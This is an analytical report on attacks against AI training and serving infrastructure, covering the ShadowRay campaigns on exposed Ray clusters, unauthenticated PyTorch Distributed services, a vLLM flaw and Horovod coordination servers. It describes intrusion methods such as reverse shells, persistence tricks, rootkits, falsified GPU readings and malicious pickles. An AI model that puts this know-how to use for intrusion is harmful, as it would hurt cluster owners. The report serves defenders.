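For most rows, Oligo showed only that the secret was available to the attackers. It did find that they had read the machines' password hashes, the scrambled form in which Linux stores login passwords, since the job history contained the command several times. It didn't report any fraudulent payments or replaced models. Attackers could have done the most damage to outsiders with the Hugging Face tokens, because anyone who later downloaded a replaced model could have run the attacker's code.

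### ShadowRay 2.0

In early November 2025, Oligo's researchers re-examined exposed Ray clusters after noticing that some of their customers used Ray. The customers' systems were not affected, but the researchers found a new campaign elsewhere that exploited the same lack of authentication. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) attribute the campaign to attackers who called themselves IronErn440 and had no apparent connection with the earlier attackers, and think it may have started in September 2024.

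The attackers began by sending a small test job to large numbers of internet addresses. As in the first campaign, the job made any machine that ran it contact a callback service, so the attackers' list included only machines whose dashboards accepted jobs.

They then submitted longer jobs that examined each machine's processors, account rights and cloud credentials. Some scripts looked for machines with at least four processors, and the attackers later raised the minimum to eight. When a script failed, the attackers could read the error message in Ray's job log, which legitimate users rely on for debugging, then correct the script and try again.

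The attackers used Ray's scheduler, which decides where work runs, to reach the rest of the cluster. A Ray program can list the working machines and assign a function to a particular one. The attackers' script assigned each listed machine a function that downloaded their software. *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure*, a summary by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that this step needed no further exploits. The attackers didn't have to steal a password for each machine, because Ray's worker processes were already running and accepting functions.

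The attackers set up other ways to stay on the machines, so deleting the original Ray job would not have removed them. They scheduled tasks to download a script from GitLab every 15 minutes, installed background services with harmless-looking names, and disguised the miner as a part of Linux. They also added their own SSH keys and opened several reverse shells, one of which lasted 22 hours.

The mining script reserved 60 percent of a cluster's processors, which Lumelsky and Elbaz interpret as an attempt to avoid notice. But they also saw clusters at 99 percent load, and one large cluster in which 60 percent of the machines were fully busy. The script apparently limited how many processors the miner took, but not the load on each one. Other attackers on the same clusters may have added to the load.

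The attackers were especially interested in Nvidia's A100 GPUs, which rented for $3 to $4 an hour. On one system, 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use while Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity, and Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded that a hidden miner was running. That is plausible, but a model loaded and waiting for requests also fills memory without using the GPU's processor. The evidence for GPU mining is stronger later in the campaign, when the attackers added a GPU mining program.

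Several groups competed for the same machines. The IronErn440 scripts searched for rival miners, shut them down and blocked connections to their mining pools. The attackers also had a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which make a server unreachable by exhausting its capacity for connections. They aimed it at a port that mining pools often use, so competitors may have been among the targets.

The compromised clusters then sent test jobs to other Ray dashboards, and each new victim could do the same. Lumelsky and Elbaz compare this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. But they also write that the attackers received the callback and then sent the main program, so it is unclear how much of the process was automated.

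#### Signs of a language model

Lumelsky and Elbaz believe that the attackers used a language model to write some of their scripts. The code contained long explanations, pointless status messages and careful error handling, all of which are unusual in malware meant to stay hidden. One comment read "Suppress the warnings inside payload as well", as though the model had copied an instruction from its user. The attackers later removed the comments.

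These signs make it likely that the attackers used a language model, but they reveal little about how much it helped. The attackers got into the clusters using demonstration code for CVE-2023-48022 that other people had already published. A model may have saved them time when they adapted the later scripts to different machines.

#### Takedowns on GitLab and GitHub

The attackers could use GitLab to distribute updates through a well-known site that company firewalls rarely block. GitLab also kept every version of their files, so the researchers could follow the changes. GitLab removed the account and its files on November 5, 2025, after a report from Oligo.

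By November 10 the attackers had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked their account on November 17, but they opened another within two hours and were still active when Lumelsky and Elbaz published their findings the next day. A takedown prevents new downloads from the old address but does not stop a miner that is already running or close an existing reverse shell, so the owners still had to clean up their machines.

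### Botnets and the rise in attempts

Other attackers were exploiting the same lack of authentication by then. Toyama (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*, analyzed records from the security company TXOne Networks and found the first attempts in April and May 2024, shortly after Oligo's original announcement. There were few, and most were attempts to open a reverse shell. In the last quarter of 2025, TXOne recorded 803 attempts: 45 in October, 386 in November and 372 in December.

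That is about a dozen attempts a day in November and December. The figure covers only attempts that TXOne could see, and Toyama does not say how many systems TXOne monitored or how many attempts succeeded. One program repeatedly trying the same address could account for many of the attempts. The increase from October to November is more informative than the total if TXOne monitored roughly the same systems throughout.

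Toyama links some of the attempts to three botnets, which are groups of hijacked machines under common control:

- RondoDox appeared in late November. The requests contained an email address already associated with its operator, which makes this the best-supported identification.
- MooBot, a variant of the older Mirai botnet, followed in late December. It mainly carries out denial-of-service attacks, and Toyama recognized it by a download address often linked to it.
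- KmsdBot arrived at the end of December. It mines cryptocurrency and also carries out denial-of-service attacks. Its operators renamed their program "deployment" so that it would look normal in the logs.

Botnet operators typically collect many known weaknesses and try them automatically on every address they can find. Being small or obscure therefore offers little protection to an exposed Ray cluster. Toyama claims that every major botnet family is racing to exploit such gaps, but the evidence covers only these three.

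### SANSAR and false GPU readings

A campaign from late October 2026 is much better documented than the attacks behind CISA's listing of CVE-2025-62593 that August. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) summarizes an investigation by Elastic Security Labs, which tracks the attackers as REF3364.

The attackers entered through an exposed "Ray job agent". This may mean the dashboard agent, which accepts jobs on its own port. Their first jobs listed the GPUs and sent the list to an outside server. Another job opened a reverse shell, which they used to add an SSH key so that they could return without Ray.

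After gaining root access, the attackers installed SANSAR, a program that starts and stops separate miners for CPUs and GPUs. It receives instructions through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. They also installed a rootkit in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and added it to the files that load every time the machine starts.

The attackers had a second way to regain access, a backdoor called netns that looks up the address of their server in a program stored on the Ethereum blockchain. No single company can delete that record the way GitLab and GitHub could remove the ShadowRay 2.0 files from their own sites, but the server it points to can still be shut down.

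The attackers also tampered with NVML, the Nvidia library from which monitoring programs get their GPU readings. Their version reported 0 percent use, a random temperature between 36 and 46 degrees Celsius, and a random power consumption between 100 and 200 watts. An administrator using Nvidia's standard tool on the machine would also have seen false values. A power meter outside the machine would still have measured the real consumption, since the altered library affects only programs on the machine.

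In 2025, Ray's dashboard apparently did not show a miner that researchers could infer from memory use. By late 2026, attackers were falsifying GPU readings at their source, so an idle GPU display was no longer good evidence that nobody was mining.

### How many Ray servers are exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz write that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet in November 2025, though elsewhere they put the number at over 200,000. Their charts come from Shodan, a search engine that regularly contacts internet addresses and records which programs respond. They compare the 2025 count with the "few thousand" servers they had seen at the time of the first campaign.

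| Source | Date | Count | What the source counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligo Security | March 2024 | Thousands | Exposed Ray servers |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | November 2025 | Over 200,000 or over 230,000 | Ray servers visible from the internet, including some decoys |
| Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* | After ShadowRay 2.0 became public | Over 5,000 | Publicly accessible Ray nodes, from unnamed "security scans" |
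| Censys (2026) | October 2025 | About 183,000 | Internet addresses with any of 43 AI tools |
| Censys | 2026, nine months later | Over 294,000 | Internet addresses with any of the same 43 tools |

The growth figures are inconsistent. A caption under one Shodan chart gives the increase as tenfold, but growth from a few thousand to 200,000 would be at least fortyfold. The chart of exposure over time begins in April 2024, so the caption may compare the latest value with a starting point of about 20,000. If so, the "thousands" in the first announcement came from a narrower count, and part of the apparent growth results from a change in method.

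Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers and record what they do, but do not estimate how many. The number of honeypots probably grew along with the number of real servers, because the publicity around ShadowRay gave researchers a good reason to set up decoys that look like Ray.

Honeypots can distort such counts considerably. *Ollama Drama*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, examined exposed copies of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, and found more than half of them in a single Amazon network. Many of these machines seemed to offer many unrelated services at once. A normal server has no reason to do this, and Censys regards it as a sign of a honeypot. Nobody appears to have published a similar analysis for Ray.

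In October 2025, Censys found about 183,000 addresses for 43 AI tools combined, fewer than Lumelsky and Elbaz reported for Ray alone a month later. The preview of Censys's 2026 report names Ollama, Langflow and LiteLLM among the tools but does not mention Ray. If Ray is included, the two methods must differ greatly, perhaps because Censys excludes more decoys; otherwise, the Censys total cannot be used to check the Ray figure.

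The 5,000 figure is more than forty times smaller than 230,000, and the gap can't be explained without a named scan. It may be an older number that journalists repeated, or a count that excludes decoys.

Even a perfect scan would not give the number of machines at risk. A thousand-machine cluster may have only one address visible from outside, and taking over that address can give access to the rest. One rented machine can also appear under several addresses over time. A response that looks like Ray also doesn't prove that the server accepts jobs from strangers. The direct test is to submit a job, as the attackers did, but researchers generally can't do that on other people's systems without permission. Oligo's findings support a figure of at least thousands of exposed servers, while the 230,000 is best understood as the number of scan results that looked like Ray.

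### What the stolen computing power was worth

In its first announcement, Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power that attackers might have compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. The only price it gave was $858,480 a year, the most that Amazon charged for a GPU machine at the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so this comes to $98 an hour. At that price, a billion dollars would pay for about 1,165 machines for a full year:

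$1,000,000,000 ÷ $858,480 ≈ 1,165

Hundreds of clusters could easily contain that many machines, but they were unlikely to all be the most expensive kind. One compromised machine that Oligo described had A6000 GPUs, which are workstation cards. At the $4 an hour per A100 that Lumelsky and Elbaz later quoted, even eight A100s would cost only $32 an hour, about a third of the price in the estimate.

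The calculation apparently also assumes a full year of use at Amazon's on-demand rate. According to the available evidence, the attackers had been active for at most about seven months, and companies that rent machines for long periods usually pay less. Some of the owners may have bought their hardware, in which case a miner raised their electricity bill and slowed their work but added no rental cost.

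The 2024 estimate depends heavily on the price assumed for each machine. Lumelsky and Elbaz valued a cluster of more than a thousand machines from the second campaign at $3 million to $4 million a year, or at most about $4,000 per machine. The price in the 2024 estimate is more than 200 times higher. If the first campaign had involved 1,165 machines of this cheaper kind, they would have been worth less than $5 million a year.

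These figures don't measure the attackers' income, which was probably less than the machines cost. If mining on a rented machine earned more than the rent, people would rent machines and mine on them legally until the profit disappeared. Mining was still profitable for the attackers because somebody else covered the cost of the machines. Pool rankings are little help in estimating their income. In the later part of ShadowRay 2.0, the attackers' account reached first place in a pool with only slightly more than 100 registered miners.

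### Models and training data

The most valuable thing on a cluster may be the model rather than the processors. On one compromised server, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a connected network drive with a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets from several years of a company's work. They write that it would expand to petabytes, which is hard to believe because one petabyte is more than 4,000 times 240 gigabytes and model weights barely shrink when compressed. The archive would still be valuable if it were far smaller than they claim.

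Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers took a password that gave full administrator rights to a company's production database. They don't report that anyone copied the archive, and they say only that the attackers could have stolen the models on other machines. MITRE's entry on the first campaign lists ten techniques, including mining and the theft of password hashes, but none covers copying a model or changing its training data.

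This is weak evidence that no theft occurred. Ray's history records the job that opens a reverse shell, but not necessarily the commands an attacker types into it afterward. One such shell stayed open for 22 hours, long enough to copy 240 gigabytes over a connection of about 24 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. To find out whether that happened, the cluster's owner would need records of its outgoing traffic from the time of the attack.

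Tampering would be even harder to detect. An attacker with root access can change the training data, the saved model or the gradients that a machine sends to the others, and training may continue without an error message. Oligo warned of this in 2024 but described no model that an attacker had altered. Mining requires much less knowledge of the victim than tampering does, since the same program works on almost any cluster, and it begins to earn coins immediately.

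Lumelsky and Elbaz did observe damage to training, but it was much cruder. To get rid of competitors, the attackers' scripts shut down any process that used more than 25 percent of a processor, unless it was identified as their own miner. An ordinary training job easily exceeds that limit.

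## How PyTorch Distributed connects workers without checking who they are

Anyone who finds an open Ray dashboard can submit a command through a documented interface. A PyTorch Distributed job instead opens several ports in stages as it starts, and the programs listening on them handle messages differently. Some store short records, some add up numbers, and some load pickles or run functions that another machine has sent.

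In the security policy that shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0, one paragraph covers c10d (the library that connects the processes of a job), the RPC package and TCPStore. It warns that they have no authorization or encryption and that they "accept connections from anywhere, and execute the workload sent without performing any checks". Older releases did not include this warning. The seven-line policy packaged with version 1.13.1, *Reporting Security Issues*, only explained how to report a flaw.

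The phrase "execute the workload sent" describes RPC exactly but fits the other parts of PyTorch Distributed less well, so how much a stranger can do depends on which parts a job uses.

### The launcher and the rendezvous

torchrun, the first part to run, starts the script named on its own command line. It doesn't take scripts over the network as Ray's Jobs API does, so the job manager or the machine's login decides who can start a process this way.

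Each worker then needs four settings: the address and port of the rank 0 machine, the total number of workers, and its own rank. With torchrun, the rendezvous assigns the ranks. PyTorch also supports a simpler setup in which the operator enters the ranks by hand, and PyTorch accepts whatever rank a process gives. None of the four settings is a secret, so a stranger's program that has them looks the same as a real worker.

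According to PyTorch's launcher documentation, the rendezvous can keep its records in a built-in c10d store, by default TCPStore, whose main advantage is that it needs no other software. The rendezvous on port 29400 and the job store on port 29500 can therefore be two instances of TCPStore, neither of which has a login. The rendezvous can also be "closed", which signals all machines not to join the next round. A stranger who could change its records might be able to prevent a job from recovering after a machine fails.

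A team can avoid TCPStore by having the workers meet through a file on a shared disk. The disk's permissions then control who can read or change the records, though the operating system enforces them, not PyTorch. Every job needs a new or empty file, and one left over from a crashed job can make the next job hang. The shared file also protects only the first step, because the workers still open network connections to exchange gradients.

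### TCPStore

A client of TCPStore can list all the names in the shared table, read or overwrite a value, delete an entry, or increase a counter. PyTorch's reference page describes no password for the store and no owner for an entry, so any program that connects can do the same.

Two features of the store prevent accidental overwrites but don't stop deliberate ones. PrefixStore adds a prefix to every name so that two parts of a program don't overwrite each other's entries, but another client can use the full name. The compare_set operation replaces a value only if the caller supplies the current one, which prevents accidents when two workers write at the same moment, but a stranger can read the current value first.

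Changes to the store can stop a job even if they don't run any code. A worker that requests a missing entry waits for it, by default for 300 seconds, and then reports an error. If an entry disappears during startup before a worker has read it, the four-machine job could sit idle for five minutes and then fail.

The store returns each value as plain bytes, and the effect of a false value depends on the program that reads it. A worker that reads the value as a network address may connect to the wrong machine, and one that unpickles it may run an attacker's code.

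The store's server listens on every interface, as the vLLM case showed, but operators can easily misread the store's address setting as limiting who can connect. PyTorch's reference page describes it as the address "the server store should run on" and uses 127.0.0.1 in its examples, so a reader would reasonably conclude that such a store accepts connections only from its own machine.

A program can limit the store to one network address by opening a socket bound to that address and passing it to TCPStore. According to PyTorch's tutorial on the store's newer networking code, this method works only with the older code, which the program has to select explicitly. The 2026 reference page lists both options without mentioning this limitation, so later versions may have removed it. Either way, the method requires changing the program. Someone who starts an existing script with torchrun usually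 doesn't create a TCPStore directly and needs a firewall instead.

### The communication backends

After the workers find each other's addresses in the store, they connect directly through a backend, a library that transfers data between them. By default, PyTorch uses NCCL for Nvidia GPUs and Gloo for CPUs.

Unless the operator chooses otherwise, Gloo connects every worker to every other at the start. For *n* workers, that makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections:

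- 4 workers need 6 connections.
- 1,000 workers need 499,500 connections.

A large training job can involve half a million connections, too many to write a separate firewall rule for each. Operators therefore tend to allow all traffic between the machines, which also lets an intruder on one machine reach the rest.

NCCL and Gloo each choose a network interface automatically, and operators can override each choice with an environment variable. These variables don't change where TCPStore listens. A team that moves both backends to a private network card may believe it has moved the whole job, while TCPStore still accepts connections through the public one.

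The backends carry arrays of numbers, which the receiver does not unpickle. A false worker could distort the average gradient, but it could not directly run code on the other machines by sending an ordinary array. PyTorch skips some consistency checks to save time. In one variant of all-reduce, for example, workers that contribute arrays of different shapes get wrong results without an error message. An optional debugging mode compares the shapes but runs somewhat slower. It would catch a programmer's mistake, but not a false gradient of the right shape.

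PyTorch 2.14, released in September, introduced nccl2, a backend that gives members of a job more access to each other's memory (PyTorch, 2026). In an ordinary exchange, both workers must call matching functions. nccl2 supports one-sided operations, in which a worker can read or write a shared region of another's memory, called a window, without any action by the other worker. This suits irregular work such as moving parts of a model between machines. However, a compromised member could also change data in a window without waiting for the other worker to request it, so it matters more who can join the group.

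### Collectives that send Python objects

A collective is an operation in which every worker in a group takes part, such as all-reduce. PyTorch also has collectives for Python objects, and these load pickles. PyTorch breaks the process into five steps:

1. The sender pickles the object and puts the bytes into an array.
2. It sends the array's size to the others.
3. The receivers reserve enough memory.
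4. The sender transmits the array.
5. The receivers unpickle the bytes.

The backend handles the fourth step like any other transfer of numbers. The fifth step is the dangerous one, because each receiver executes the instructions in the pickle.

These functions are less exposed than the store because an outsider must join the group, take over a member or alter the traffic between members before delivering an object. If the four-machine job uses all_gather_object, which collects an object from every worker and gives all of them the full list, one compromised worker can then send a harmful pickle to the other three in a single operation. Another function, recv_object_list, accepts objects from any member if the programmer doesn't name a sender.

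PyTorch has a version of all_gather_object that also checks the type of each object. The check is meant to catch programming errors and runs after the objects have been unpickled, so it's too late to stop code in a pickle from running.

Version 2.14 added a more useful protection by letting object collectives use weights_only=True, a mode that restricts what a pickle can do. PyTorch already offered this mode for loading saved models. According to PyTorch, it can improve the security of a training cluster, but it is described as a supported mode rather than a new default, so developers of existing programs probably have to turn it on. The 2.6.0 policy calls the same mode secure "to our knowledge" for model files, but warns that it has a larger attack surface than safetensors, a format for storing arrays without Python instructions.

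### Remote procedure calls

The remote procedure call (RPC) package lets one process run a function in another and get the result back. It suits programs whose machines do different jobs, for example when one holds part of a model and another sends it work. Ordinary data-parallel training, in which every machine runs the same code on different data, doesn't need RPC. It usually uses PyTorch's DistributedDataParallel, which works with collectives.

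A program has to start RPC explicitly. A job that never starts it does not have this weakness, even if a scanner reports it because PyTorch is installed. A team with such a report can first check whether its own code, or a library it uses, starts RPC.

Three CVE entries about RPC each describe part of the same mechanism. The sender packs a function and its arguments into an object called a PythonUDF (for "user-defined function") and pickles it. The receiver unpickles the object, calls the function and sends back the result.

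| CVE entry | Part of the mechanism | Versions named |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-5480 | The receiver calls whatever function arrives | Before 2.2.2 |
| CVE-2024-7804 | The receiver unpickles the object without a security check | Up to 2.3.1 |
| CVE-2024-48063 | The same kind of loading in RemoteModule, which uses RPC | Up to 2.4.1 |

The first entry, NVD's *CVE-2024-5480 Detail* (2024), explains that a worker can send one of Python's built-in functions, such as eval, which treats text as program code, and the machine that started the training will execute it. The attacker needs no specially built pickle because RPC normally executes the functions workers send, including ones the programmer didn't expect.

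The second entry, GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025), concerns the step before that. The security company Miggo traces the flaw to a function in RPC that passes data from the network to Python's unpickler. A harmful pickle can therefore run code before RPC has a function to call. A list of permitted functions, checked just before the call, would stop the misuse of eval but not this attack. To stop both, PyTorch would have to run the check before unpickling or restrict the unpickler, which would also limit the functions that legitimate users can send.

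The version numbers in these entries are probably just the releases the reporters tested, not a series of fixes. The second entry describes unchecked PythonUDF objects in version 2.3.1, although the first could be read to mean that 2.2.2 had solved the problem. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063*, a page in the Linux distribution's security tracker, covers the third entry and lists Debian's package of PyTorch 2.6.0 as vulnerable, with no fixed version. Debian nevertheless calls the report a "non issue" because PyTorch documents the feature for internal use only. The first entry was later rejected and the second withdrawn for similar reasons.

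If all four machines run under one account and have access to the same files, an intruder who controls one worker may gain little from the machine that started the job. The intruder gains much more if that machine also holds cloud credentials or private data that the workers can't read.

### A private address that did not restrict vLLM

CVE-2025-47277 affected vLLM, a program for running language models, when it passed data between machines. The vulnerability shows how TCPStore and pickle together can expose a machine even when its operator followed the instructions.

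While a language model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed in a key-value (KV) cache. Some installations process the user's text on one machine and write the answer on another, so the first machine has to send its cache to the second. A vLLM component called PyNcclPipe sent the cache between GPUs as numbers and used a separate channel to send control messages between CPUs as Python objects.

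Suppose the receiving machine has two network addresses, a private one for the cluster and a public one. The operator enters the private address in vLLM's --kv-ip setting, as NVD describes, and expects only the private network to reach the transfer service. vLLM passes the address to TCPStore. The other machine uses it to connect, but the store's server ignores it and listens on the public address too. If the firewall allows the connection, a stranger without an account could send a malicious pickle in place of a control message and take control of the server.

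The operator was unlikely to notice the problem because the other machine connected through the private address, as intended, and the transfer worked normally. A successful test would not have shown that the public address also accepted connections. To find that out, someone had to list the machine's open ports or try to connect from outside.

The flaw affected only installations of vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 that used PyNcclPipe with V0, the older of vLLM's two engines, and it was fixed in 0.8.5. GitLab's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) records that someone had also reported TCPStore's behavior privately to PyTorch, whose developers replied that it was intentional. The fix therefore went into vLLM alone, and developers of other programs that give TCPStore a private address have to build their own workaround.

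The fix also did not cover every store that vLLM opens. According to vLLM's security guide, the program uses PyTorch Distributed even on a single machine, which can create a TCPStore that listens on all interfaces. Someone who runs a model on one rented server may therefore have an open port for connecting workers, even though no other machine needs to use it. The guide advises operators to block all incoming connections except those to the port that serves users.

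#### Two severity scores

GitLab's entry gives the flaw a severity of 9.8, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* gives it 7.5 and rates it Moderate, two levels below Critical. Under CVSS 3.1, the damage a successful attack could do contributes the same 5.87 points to both scores. The difference comes from exploitability, which is 8.22 multiplied by four factors: where the attacker has to be, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account, and whether a user has to act.

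GitLab: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Red Hat: 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.62

Adding these to 5.87 and rounding up to one decimal place gives 9.8 and 7.5. GitLab assumes an easy attack from anywhere on the network, while Red Hat assumes a difficult attack from a neighboring network, partly because its products place vLLM machines on an isolated network by default.

That is a good reason for a lower score on Red Hat's products, but its other reasons are less convincing for everyone else. Red Hat points out that few installations use the affected configuration, which limits how many people are at risk but does not protect those who use it. It also argues that an attacker needs a misconfigured or poorly separated system where the service uses a public interface. But on a machine with a public address, the service used the public interface even if the operator had configured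 vLLM correctly. The remaining protection was the firewall, and operators who trusted the private address had less reason to check the firewall.

### Debugging servers on every worker

PyTorch has since added another service that listens for connections. Large training jobs sometimes hang because one worker is waiting for another, and finding the cause can mean logging in to hundreds of machines. *Distributed Debug Server*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, presents a tool that collects the debugging information in one place. Every worker runs a small web server, and a page on the rank 0 machine requests data from all of them. The developers tested simple requests with 100,000 workers.

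The debug server can show which functions each worker is running, record its performance and help inspect TCPStore. This information could reveal a good deal about a company's training code. Unlike Ray's Jobs API, the tools in the announcement are not meant to run code that a visitor supplies. But Ray's dashboard had a profiler that was only supposed to measure performance, and a flaw in it let visitors run commands.

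The main page uses port 25999 by default, while each worker's server takes a temporary port. PyTorch binds the workers' servers to "::", the IPv6 counterpart of 0.0.0.0. The function that starts these servers lets the programmer choose the ports but not the address. The temporary ports do little to hide the servers, because each worker posts its server's address in a TCPStore so that other processes can find it.

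Unlike TCPStore, the debug server runs only if the program starts it, and it needs two packages that PyTorch does not install by default. PyTorch labels it experimental, restricts its use to trusted networks and warns against exposing it to the internet, so it should be rare on ordinary jobs. But PyTorch's tutorial on diagnosing stuck jobs uses it, and an engineer who adds it to a script during an emergency may forget to remove it.

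### New reports about files and the record of attacks

The highest-numbered entries in Debian's list of PyTorch vulnerabilities are eight consecutive 2026 CVEs that concern files rather than network ports. They cover ways of loading models, compiled programs and saved training states, and four describe unsafe deserialization. None of the eight titles mentions TCPStore or RPC.

Two of those four involve distributed checkpoints, copies of a job's state that many workers save in pieces so that training can resume after a failure. Workers usually keep them on shared storage. A firewall around the training ports does not protect a job that loads a checkpoint someone else has changed, so write access to that storage needs as much care as network access.

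There is much less public evidence of attacks on PyTorch's network interfaces than on Ray's. The NVD, GitLab and Red Hat entries for the vLLM flaw explain how an attack could work, but neither they nor the entries for the three RPC reports describe any victims. However, NVD labels vLLM's own advisory as containing exploit information, so attackers have had technical details to work from since 2025.

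Ray is probably an easier target than PyTorch, because its dashboard often stays up for months and accepts commands in a documented format. A PyTorch job's ports close when training ends, and an attacker may need to know how the particular program uses them. But attacks on PyTorch would be harder for outsiders to discover. Oligo Security reconstructed the first ShadowRay attacks from the job history on exposed dashboards, and a plain PyTorch job does not publish such a history.

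## Unauthenticated coordination servers in Horovod

Horovod usually starts its workers over SSH, a remote login protocol that requires valid credentials. But the workers may then find each other through a web server that has no login. Researchers have described two flaws that let an attacker run code through such servers, CVE-2024-10190 and CVE-2026-31234, and neither has a fix.

### What Horovod does

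Horovod lets a training program written for one GPU run on many. A programmer adds a few lines to the script, mainly to start Horovod and wrap the optimizer. The workers then combine their gradients with all-reduce, as they do in PyTorch. According to Horovod's *API*, this operation averages the gradients by default. In *Horovod v0.21*, Uber's Brown (2020) called it the industry's standard solution for spreading training over hundreds of GPUs.

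Workers communicate through other libraries, including Gloo, which PyTorch also uses, and MPI, a much older standard for exchanging messages between programs on supercomputers. According to the notes in *def run()*, the source of Horovod's Python launch function, the default is MPI if the installation includes it, and Gloo otherwise.

### How the launcher starts workers

A researcher using Horovod runs one command, horovodrun, with a list of the machines, instead of starting torchrun on each of the four machines as PyTorch requires. The blogger 罗西的思考 (2021), in *[源码解析] 深度学习分布式训练框架 horovod (3)*, traces horovodrun through Horovod's source code. With Gloo, the launcher opens an SSH connection to each remote machine and starts the training script there. The launcher turns off password login, so it needs an SSH key that the other machines accept. It also turns off strict checks of the machines'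 identities, so it connects to an unfamiliar machine without asking the user to confirm.

Before starting the workers, the launcher starts a web server that stores values under names. The server does the same job as PyTorch's TCPStore, but over HTTP. The launcher picks a free port for it and passes its address and port to the workers as environment variables. Each worker then stores its own network address with a PUT request and looks up the other workers' addresses with GET requests.

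When the server receives a PUT request, it takes the value's name from the URL, reads the number of bytes specified in the request and stores them, without requiring a password or checking who sent the request. If the job runs on several machines, the server has to accept connections from the network, because the other machines can't reach it on loopback. The port can change from job to job, so attackers can't look for it at a fixed number, as they can with Ray's 8265, but anyone on the same network can still try every port.

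Horovod also uses a key-value server to deliver code. A researcher can give the launcher a Python function instead of a script name. The launcher stores the function on the server and starts the workers with a command that contains the server's address and port. Each worker fetches the function, runs it and stores the result for the launcher to collect. Because the launcher starts this server before it chooses between MPI and Gloo, MPI jobs can have one too.

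### Elastic mode

An ordinary Horovod job stops if one of its machines fails. Elastic mode lets workers join and leave during a run. One purpose is to save money by using spare cloud machines, which providers rent out at discounts of up to 90 percent but can take back at any time. *Elastic Horovod*, the project's design document, reports that moving Horovod's tests to such machines cut the cost from $0.90 to $0.29 per GPU per hour.

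A process called the driver coordinates an elastic job, preferably on a separate machine without a GPU. Suppose the provider takes back one of the four machines and later offers a replacement:

1. The next all-reduce fails on the other three workers, which return to the last state they saved in memory.
2. They contact the driver, which gives them new ranks. The worker that has run longest becomes rank 0 and sends its copy of the model to the others.
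3. The driver keeps checking which machines are available. When the replacement appears, it notifies the workers, each of which runs a small server for these messages.
4. The workers save their progress and contact the driver again. It starts a worker on the new machine over SSH and assigns the ranks for all four.

The coordination server must therefore stay available throughout the run. The driver also needs the address of each worker's notification server, so each worker registers it with the driver.

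### Where the code runs

MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in ElasticRendezvousHandler in horovod/horovod* (2025) describes CVE-2024-10190, a flaw in the elastic server's request handler. The ordinary server only stores the bytes it receives, but the elastic one also loads them with cloudpickle, so an attacker who sends it a malicious pickle can run code on the coordinating machine. The genuine pickles probably contain the workers' addresses, which a plain data format without instructions could carry just as well.

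The coordinating machine is a valuable target even if it has no GPU. The driver logs in to the workers over SSH, so code running under its account can probably do the same. The driver also chooses which worker is rank 0, and the other workers receive that worker's copy of the model.

NVD's *CVE-2026-31234 Detail* (2026) explains that the server stores whatever anyone sends, and a worker that later fetches the value loads it with cloudpickle. The attacker's code then runs on the worker rather than on the server, which never loads the pickle. The training function is an obvious example of such a value, and because all four workers fetch the same function, one false entry could reach all of them.

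| | CVE-2024-10190 | CVE-2026-31234 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the value | Normally a worker, but anyone who can reach the server | Normally the launcher or a worker, but anyone who can reach the server |
| Who reads and loads it | The elastic server | A worker |
| Where the code runs | The coordinating machine | The worker |
| Timing | Any time while the elastic server is running | Before the genuine value arrives, according to NVD |

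Operators shouldn't rely on the genuine value arriving first. In the server code that 罗西的思考 quotes, a new value replaces any earlier one with the same name, so the order of arrival may matter less than NVD's description suggests.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-31234* (2026) nevertheless gives the flaw the same 9.8 as the elastic one, on the assumption that an attack is easy. CVSS usually treats an attack that depends on winning a race as difficult. With that one change, the exploitability part of the score falls from 3.89 to 2.22:

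8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22

Adding the 5.87 points for damage and rounding up gives 8.1, which is High rather than Critical. That score seems fairer if the timing condition is real, though the difference in score matters little to a team with a server that untrusted users can reach.

### Message signing with a shared key

Some other Horovod services use a secret key. When Horovod runs on Spark, a system for processing data on many machines, a task service on each machine replaces SSH. The design document compares this service to sshd, the program that accepts SSH logins. If the service took commands from anyone, it would be as dangerous as Ray's open Jobs API.

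Horovod's Spark code in version 0.28.1 creates a secret key for each run and gives it to the driver service, the task services and the programs that connect to them. Both ends of each connection have the same key, which strongly suggests that they use it to sign messages. Ray's code for running Horovod jobs describes the key as a "Secret used for communication between workers".

The usual way to sign a message with a shared key is HMAC. The sender computes a short tag from the key *K* and the message *m*:

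tag = H((*K* ⊕ *a*) ‖ H((*K* ⊕ *b*) ‖ *m*))

H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value that is practically impossible to predict or reverse. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, ‖ joins them end to end, and *a* and *b* are fixed public constants. The second round of hashing is needed because, with some common hash functions, an attacker who sees the tag from a single round can add text to the message and compute a valid tag for the longer message without the key.

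The receiver recomputes the tag from its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the tags differ. If the message is pickled, the receiver must check the tag before loading it. Wove, an unrelated Python tool that sends tasks to other machines, signs its requests with HMAC so that the receiver can check them before unpacking the task.

HMAC doesn't encrypt messages, and anyone who has the key can sign a harmful one, so the key has to reach the workers secretly. A comment in Horovod's Spark code reads "We assume that folks caring about security will enable Spark RPC encryption". Without that encryption, someone who can read a team's traffic may be able to copy the key.

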